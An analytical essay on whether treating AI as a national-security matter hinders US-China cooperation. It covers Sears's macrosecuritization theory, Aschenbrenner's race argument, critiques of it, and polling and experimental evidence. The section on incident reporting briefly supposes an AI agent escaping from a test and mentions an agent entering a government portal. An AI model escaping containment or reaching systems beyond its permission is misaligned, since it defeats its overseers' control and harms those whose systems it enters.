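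The flu framework targets *p* by promising vaccine in advance, much as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund made it affordable for China and India to join. Lowering *C* is harder, because a government under pressure can close an airport within hours. Security language can also raise *V* by attracting funding for vaccines that would otherwise not exist, so toning it down would not always lead to more sharing.

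### Virus samples and AI incidents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 faces a similar problem. If a Chinese company reports that one of its AI agents escaped from a test, other developers can check their own agents for the same fault, but the company risks foreign bans on its products, as South Africa risked losing flights. The experience with disease suggests that governments could promise not to punish whoever reports first, and that the reporter could receive something definite in return, such as a fix for the fault or a test that detects it.

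The comparison is weaker when it comes to who holds the information. Brazil's laws slowed access to Zika virus samples in 2016, but the virus soon reached Puerto Rico and American scientists collected it there, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. The records of an AI agent's escape may exist only on the developer's computers, so a company can hide an incident for much longer than a country can hide an epidemic. Love's remedy might still work, since a government could require incident reports from any company that wants to sell AI models in its market. But neither Washington nor Beijing would have much leverage over the other's companies that do not sell in its market.

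The benefits would also be distributed differently. Indonesia had the virus but could not make enough vaccine, so it needed a contract that promised it some. The United States and China both build advanced models and employ people who can repair them, so they can exchange reports with each other. Countries without such developers are closer to Indonesia's position. Australia, for example, depends on a foreign company to explain what went wrong when an OpenAI agent entered its government portal in 2026.

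The largest difference between an H5N1 outbreak and an AI incident is that the AI incident involves a product a company designed, and a full report might reveal how the company built it. In this respect, an AI incident is more like a laboratory accident than a natural outbreak. Governments have been much less open about laboratory accidents, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

A flu laboratory usually needs the virus or its genetic sequence, but an AI developer can describe a test and its result without handing over the model. However, a result showing that a model can hack into power stations also reveals national strength, and officials who think of AI as a weapon will want to keep it secret. They would have less reason to withhold the test itself, which the other country could run on its own models without disclosing the results.

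## Does a national-security framing prevent cooperation? The argument and the evidence

Officials who think of AI as a weapon have a reason to hide test results that could make everyone safer. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed a general theory of this kind of problem to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers to all humanity. He concluded that great powers usually end up fearing each other more than the danger. Sears defended the theory as a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023).

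### Sears's argument

Anyone who presents a danger as a threat to humanity has to compete with people who present it as a contest between nations. In 1946, the atomic bomb could be described as a menace to civilization or as the weapon that would deter the Soviet army. A threat to humanity calls for restraint and openness, while a threat from a rival calls for nearly the opposite policies, secrecy and superior force.

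No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers have to agree on which description to adopt. Sears names three conditions that influence their choice: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups behind each description are, and what leaders believe about the threat. Rivalry tends to favor the national description. Once leaders adopt it, they put their own country's power first and do too little about the danger to everyone, which Sears calls macrosecuritization failure.

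Sears examined ten cases, three of them in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Gideon Futerman, a researcher who has applied the theory to AI, counts four of the ten as at least partial successes. The last column below, which is not part of Sears's theory, gives a reason other than framing for each outcome.

| Danger | Outcome | An interest that would predict the same outcome |
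|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1940s | Failure | Stalin wanted a bomb, and Washington wanted to keep its lead |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | The superpowers wanted fewer nuclear rivals |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Nixon thought the weapons were nearly useless |
| Ozone hole | Partial success | Substitutes were cheap |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success | The arms race was straining the Soviet economy |
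| Global warming | Failure | Replacing coal and oil was expensive |
| A ban on nuclear weapons | Failure | Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Replacing coal and oil is still expensive |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Farming, fishing and logging are profitable |
| AI | Failure | Each power hopes for a military and commercial lead |

(Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide.)

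Interests can explain the outcomes in all ten cases, so these cases cannot show that framing affected the outcomes. This does not refute Sears, because it is easy to think of a suitable interest once the outcome is known. But the theory needs better evidence than a count of successes and failures.

### Circularity, selection and reverse causation

Sears says macrosecuritization fails when someone with standing presents a danger as a threat to humanity, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Because this result is part of the definition, it is true by definition that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger. Futerman at first used the definition as though it were evidence, and admitted that this was badly worded after a reader objected. The claim that the national-security framing causes the failure does need evidence. To test it, a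 researcher would have to establish which framing prevailed without looking at what governments then did.

The definition also sets a very high standard for success. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not neutralize the danger of nuclear war, but it was a useful agreement between governments that saw each other as mortal enemies. If Sears is right that national framing stops states from removing a danger, it may still allow them to cooperate on reducing it. This distinction matters for the United States and China because they have so far discussed only modest steps.

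The choice of cases is also a problem. Four of the ten concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent tests. All ten are also dangers that somebody presented as threats to humanity, which leaves out smallpox. The superpowers helped eradicate smallpox while calling it a health problem, which suggests that governments can sometimes cooperate very well without presenting a danger as a threat to humanity.

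The most serious objection is that governments may choose their words to suit policies they have already chosen. Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb ten months before Baruch told the United Nations to choose between world peace and world destruction. Interests could also produce both the words and the policy. Suppose that half of all global dangers are cheap to fix and half are expensive, and that governments cooperate on 90% of the cheap ones and 10% of the expensive ones, whatever anyone says. Suppose also that leaders speak of humanity in 80% of the cheap cases, where it commits them to little, and in 20% of the expensive ones. Then the rate of cooperation is

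- where leaders speak of humanity: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%;
- where they speak of national security: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

In this example, a historian would see cooperation almost three times as often where leaders spoke of humanity, even though their words had no effect.

Other writers accept that states fail to act on such dangers but give different reasons. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* argues that sovereign states depend on the assumption that the future has no end. A claim that humanity may not survive challenges that assumption, so officials reinterpret the danger as something people can live with indefinitely. The article finds this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

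Matthew Rendall argues that nuclear weapons survive because they push risk onto later generations, and he extends the point to AI in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be fatal. In it, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark, earning five times as much money at each rung. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung that is. A company would be tempted to climb even if it had no foreign rival and nobody had ever mentioned national security.

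### Aschenbrenner's case for national security

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

1. AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, and will then improve each other very quickly.
2. The country that gets there first will gain a decisive military advantage, possibly even over states with nuclear weapons.
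3. A treaty would not hold, because a country that broke it could pull ahead within months and might stay ahead permanently.
4. The American government should therefore take charge of development, protect the models from theft, and build as large a lead as it can.
5. A lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, perhaps including six extra months at the most dangerous stage. A lead of one or two months would not.

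Aschenbrenner cared about humanity's survival. He thought the technical problem of making AI safe could be solved with enough time, and that an American lead was the best way to get that time. He also wrote that he opposed dictators because nobody knows which values are right and a free society lets people try different ones, not because American values were better.

### Futerman's reply

Futerman found that Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. It uses "existential" 7 times, but only once clearly about the danger from AI itself, and 3 times about a race with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who included the essay among their 25 texts, similarly read it as saying that the "free world" needs protection from China. Most of the other technical and scientific texts they studied describe humanity as what is in danger. One of these is the Center for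 AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Futerman's main objection is that Aschenbrenner presented a choice as a forecast, when treating superintelligence as a national-security matter would itself help bring about the race he described. Sears's cases suggest that this approach has a poor record. Futerman also found the argument circular, because Aschenbrenner rejected a pause on national-security grounds and then supported the national-security approach on the grounds that a pause was not an option.

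Futerman also doubted that a government would use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. An agency that believes the country's survival depends on being ahead will rarely feel far enough ahead to stop. This is the strongest part of the reply, because Aschenbrenner's plan depends on slowing down just when the goal looks closest.

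If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a government would have a reason to attack a rival before the rival finished building it. Futerman argues that this danger should make both governments more willing to agree not to build it. It might, but only if each could see what the other was building. A government that could not see this would still have a reason to attack, because it could not be sure that its rival was not building superintelligence.

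### Do incentives matter more than words?

Critics of Futerman replied that he treated the problem as a choice between stories and neglected incentives. They argued that if breaking a treaty would bring permanent dominance, governments will break it however they describe AI. They accepted that Aschenbrenner could be wrong to claim that treaties are unstable, but said Futerman has to show this, and also that trying for an agreement that might collapse is safer than trying to win.

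Futerman conceded that instability was the best argument against a treaty to stop development, but said this did not mean governments should race. Governments could still set technical standards, test models and impose legal duties on developers, none of which requires a treaty or an emergency.

A simple game shows how words and incentives can both matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each of two countries a value of 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3, because racing brings its own dangers, and the other gets 0. Suppose, in addition, that each gets 1 if both race. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if

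5*p* > 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/3.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 4.5, because the winner gains more power. Holding back then makes sense only if *p* is above 2/3. If racing alone is worth 5 or more, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, a government should race no matter how much it trusts its rival.

Nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to the country that built it first, so officials have to estimate that value, as well as *p*. Framing can change these estimates, though not the actual value. Persuading officials that the winner will rule the world raises their estimate of the value, and persuading them that China is already racing lowers their estimate of *p*. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation is realistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks of a race, so its argument also depends on what governments believe. Framing probably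 matters most where the stakes are high and the facts are unclear, as with AI. It mattered less for the later cuts in CFCs, when governments had a good idea of what substitutes cost.

### What has happened since 2024

Parts of Aschenbrenner's position soon entered official debate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. In 2025 the White House began describing AI development as a race. But private companies still develop the leading American models, and in 2026 the government asked them for testing and audits instead of taking over their work. The large American lead that Aschenbrenner wanted also looks harder to achieve, judging by the test scores Abiri cites.

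Futerman's warning has held up only in part. Washington and Beijing have agreed on nothing that would slow AI development, as one would expect from Sears's theory. But in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, while American officials still spoke of winning. So a national-security framing did not prevent all cooperation. It may have kept the agreements small, though governments that distrust each other usually start small anyway.

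### Predictions that help to come true

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, questioned whether security agencies were bound to take over AI. Leicht was responding to the March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Leicht treats securitization as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production in the middle and the internet near the other end.

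Leicht saw little sign in early 2025 that AI development was becoming like the Manhattan Project. Military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defense budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. Private investors were already funding AI progress, and many of Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

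In Leicht's account, several groups nevertheless gain from predicting securitization. Large developers can use security requirements to keep out smaller competitors, and defense contractors win business. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will agree to safeguards on a strategic one. Others then adjust their proposals to the change they expect, which helps cause it.

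Leicht warned that the change would be hard to reverse. Secrecy would exclude outside experts and voters from the debate, and agencies would defend their new budgets. Competition between companies could become competition between armed forces, increasing the pressure to cut corners on safety.

Some of Leicht's evidence is now out of date. Within five months the White House wrote of a race for global dominance, and an intelligence chief now leads Trump's AI task force. But Leicht was right that commercial interests would resist a takeover, since American developers remain private and Nvidia won permission to sell better chips to China.

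Other writers make a similar complaint about the story of a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story. The paper adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on how policy gets made: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews critics' arguments that the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

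If these writers are right, the interests of companies and agencies, rather than those of the country as a whole, explain much of the framing. This complicates the dispute between Futerman and his critics, because a story that companies promote for profit can still have a real effect if it persuades a president. The critics may also be too confident about China. The State Council's 2017 plan already called AI a focus of international competition, so Beijing did not need to get the idea from Silicon Valley.

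### When national measures protect others too

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a position between Sears and Aschenbrenner. They accept that national and global security often conflict, but argue that a government trying only to protect itself can also protect other countries. Suppose the United States fears that terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon. It could require developers to limit what their models will do in biology and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. These rules would make people in China safer too. Governments also share an interest in keeping such weapons from private groups, because every state wants to be the only one that can use large-scale force on its territory.

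Even a measure aimed at China could help everyone. If Washington makes American companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, criminals will also find the weights harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think it matters which danger a government emphasizes and how it responds. National action against weapons, hackers or uncontrollable AI could be a step toward joint action, partly because governments already have agencies that can start the work. But a government that mainly wants to beat its rival is more likely to militarize AI and take risks, and in the extreme case another country might bomb its data centers.

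Their historical example is biological weapons, which they believe states first gave up for national reasons and then jointly banned. The example supports their argument less than they suggest, because the Soviet Union expanded its program after signing the ban.

National safeguards on AI are also limited because a terrorist will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If only American models can help design a weapon, American rules protect the whole world. If an unprotected Chinese model can do the same a few months later, the American rules lose most of their value, and so would Chinese rules if the positions were reversed. National measures delay the threat, but not for long when the two countries are close in capability. That gives each government a selfish reason to care about the other's safeguards, even if it never appeals to the interests of humanity.

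### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears hoped that governments would learn to treat the survival of humanity as the purpose of security policy. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) admire the attempt but worry that powerful states would probably decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures would protect it. The result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Governments have often justified wars and interventions in the name of humanity or civilization, and have sometimes treated whole peoples as outside both.

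Hobson and Corry also doubt that the idea of security can simply be transferred from the state to the planet. The idea developed alongside armies, borders and secrecy, and applying it to the planet may involve them too. Because risks never entirely disappear, applying it to them could make emergency powers permanent. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilization. Bostrom considered whether constant surveillance of everybody might then be necessary.

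This warning fits some proposals for AI much better than others. If the United States and China agreed that only existing developers could train the most powerful models, and that the two countries would inspect everyone else, India or Brazil could reasonably see the agreement as a cartel. China made much the same complaint about the 1963 test ban. Reporting accidents, by contrast, gives nobody new power over others. A global rule is more credible if it binds the countries that wrote it at least as tightly as everyone else, and those countries would have to accept inspection themselves to prove that it does.

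### Experiments on how people react

In principle, an experiment can test whether framing causes a change in opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of AI and then compare the groups' opinions. Because the assignment is random, interests cannot explain the difference. But few experiments have done this for cooperation between the United States and China.

The closest one is several years old. In 2018, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results as GovAI (2019). GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

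- a nationalist one, in which a National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- one about the risk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- one about the same risk and our common humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

They then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect on support for military investment, reducing agreement by 27%. None of the three articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation.

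This is weak evidence that warning about a race makes people less eager to join it. The experiment tested three articles on two questions, which gave it six chances to find an effect. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Each article also quoted a different person, so readers may have reacted to Musk rather than to the warning. And because even the comparison group had read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of first hearing about one.

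The answers also suggest that many Americans do not see the choice that Sears describes. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). Only those who read the article quoting Musk were more inclined to treat the policies as alternatives.

In a later experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive description reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies for adopting AI. Emphasizing AI's benefits can therefore weaken support for rules at home, though this is only weak evidence about agreements with a rival.

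*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reminded internet users in China of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese companies. Both reminders made people more willing to give private companies their data. The effect was larger among men and college graduates, and nationalism was the likely reason. This is the best experimental support for Zeng's view that security talk can mobilize the Chinese public, because people offered their own data instead of only expressing an opinion. It also suggests that American sanctions can help Chinese AI companies by making people more willing to share data with them.

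A much smaller test points in the other direction. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from an online community interested in AI risk to estimate the chances of US-China cooperation. About half first imagined being president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough, and their estimates were 5 to 7 percentage points higher. They put the chance of a lasting mutual pause, for example, at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. If individual answers typically varied by 20 points, chance alone would often produce gaps of this size. The test also measured what people expected, which may differ from what they wanted.

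An experiment on climate change shows how a better study could work. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) gave 1,654 people either a factual report or a letter from an imagined future person or child. The letter from a future person changed average support for climate policies by −0.01 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). The researchers had announced their predictions beforehand, compared the letters with a serious alternative, and had enough participants to rule out anything but a small effect. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment comparing descriptions of AI as a race, a market and a shared danger. Such a study might well find that reading a few paragraphs has little effect, but it would not show what effect years of speeches have.

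### What the polls add

Americans' survey answers about AI competition depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% consider it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March poll with a similar result, though a campaign by artists who want AI regulated paid for that poll.

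These results are compatible because most people would like both safety and a lead over China, and they show which they prefer only when they have to give something up. American leaders therefore probably have more freedom to accept safeguards than talk of an AI race suggests.

However, people who fear AI do not necessarily want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People who call AI risky may mean that it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. If so, a campaign about the dangers of AI could increase support for an arms race unless it also explained why arming would make the danger worse.

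### Separating the effect of framing from the effect of interests

The participants in all these studies were ordinary people, but a few dozen officials decide what the United States and China agree to. Officials know more, care more about their careers and hear the same arguments every day, so a short text might affect them less. An experiment with officials would be better evidence, particularly if it kept the facts about costs and capabilities the same and changed only the framing.

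Historians can look for moments when the framing changed but the interests did not. An unexpected change of leader might provide one if the new leader faced the same trade-offs and the same rival. Secret records also help. If officials used the language of a race in public but weighed practical gains and losses in private, the language was probably for show. If they also used it among themselves, and because of it rejected a useful agreement that would have required little of them, framing would be the better explanation. The records of Reagan's cabinet on ozone allow this kind of check, but those on AI will probably stay closed for decades.

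For now, the best comparisons come from the talks. The dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The gap between American and Chinese models did not change that month, so the lapse looks like an effect of framing, but the tariff war could also explain it. By the time the dialogue resumed in 2026, a trade truce and several frightening accidents had given both governments new reasons to talk, although the White House still spoke of dominance. Xiao insists that the language of a race is "not merely rhetorical" because it changes how people in both countries understand the relationship. That may be true, but in this case the reasons to talk outweighed the effect of the language.

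The trade truce expires around January 10, 2027, which may provide another comparison. If the truce lapses and the incident channel stops working while both governments still describe AI as they do now, a change in wording cannot be the cause.
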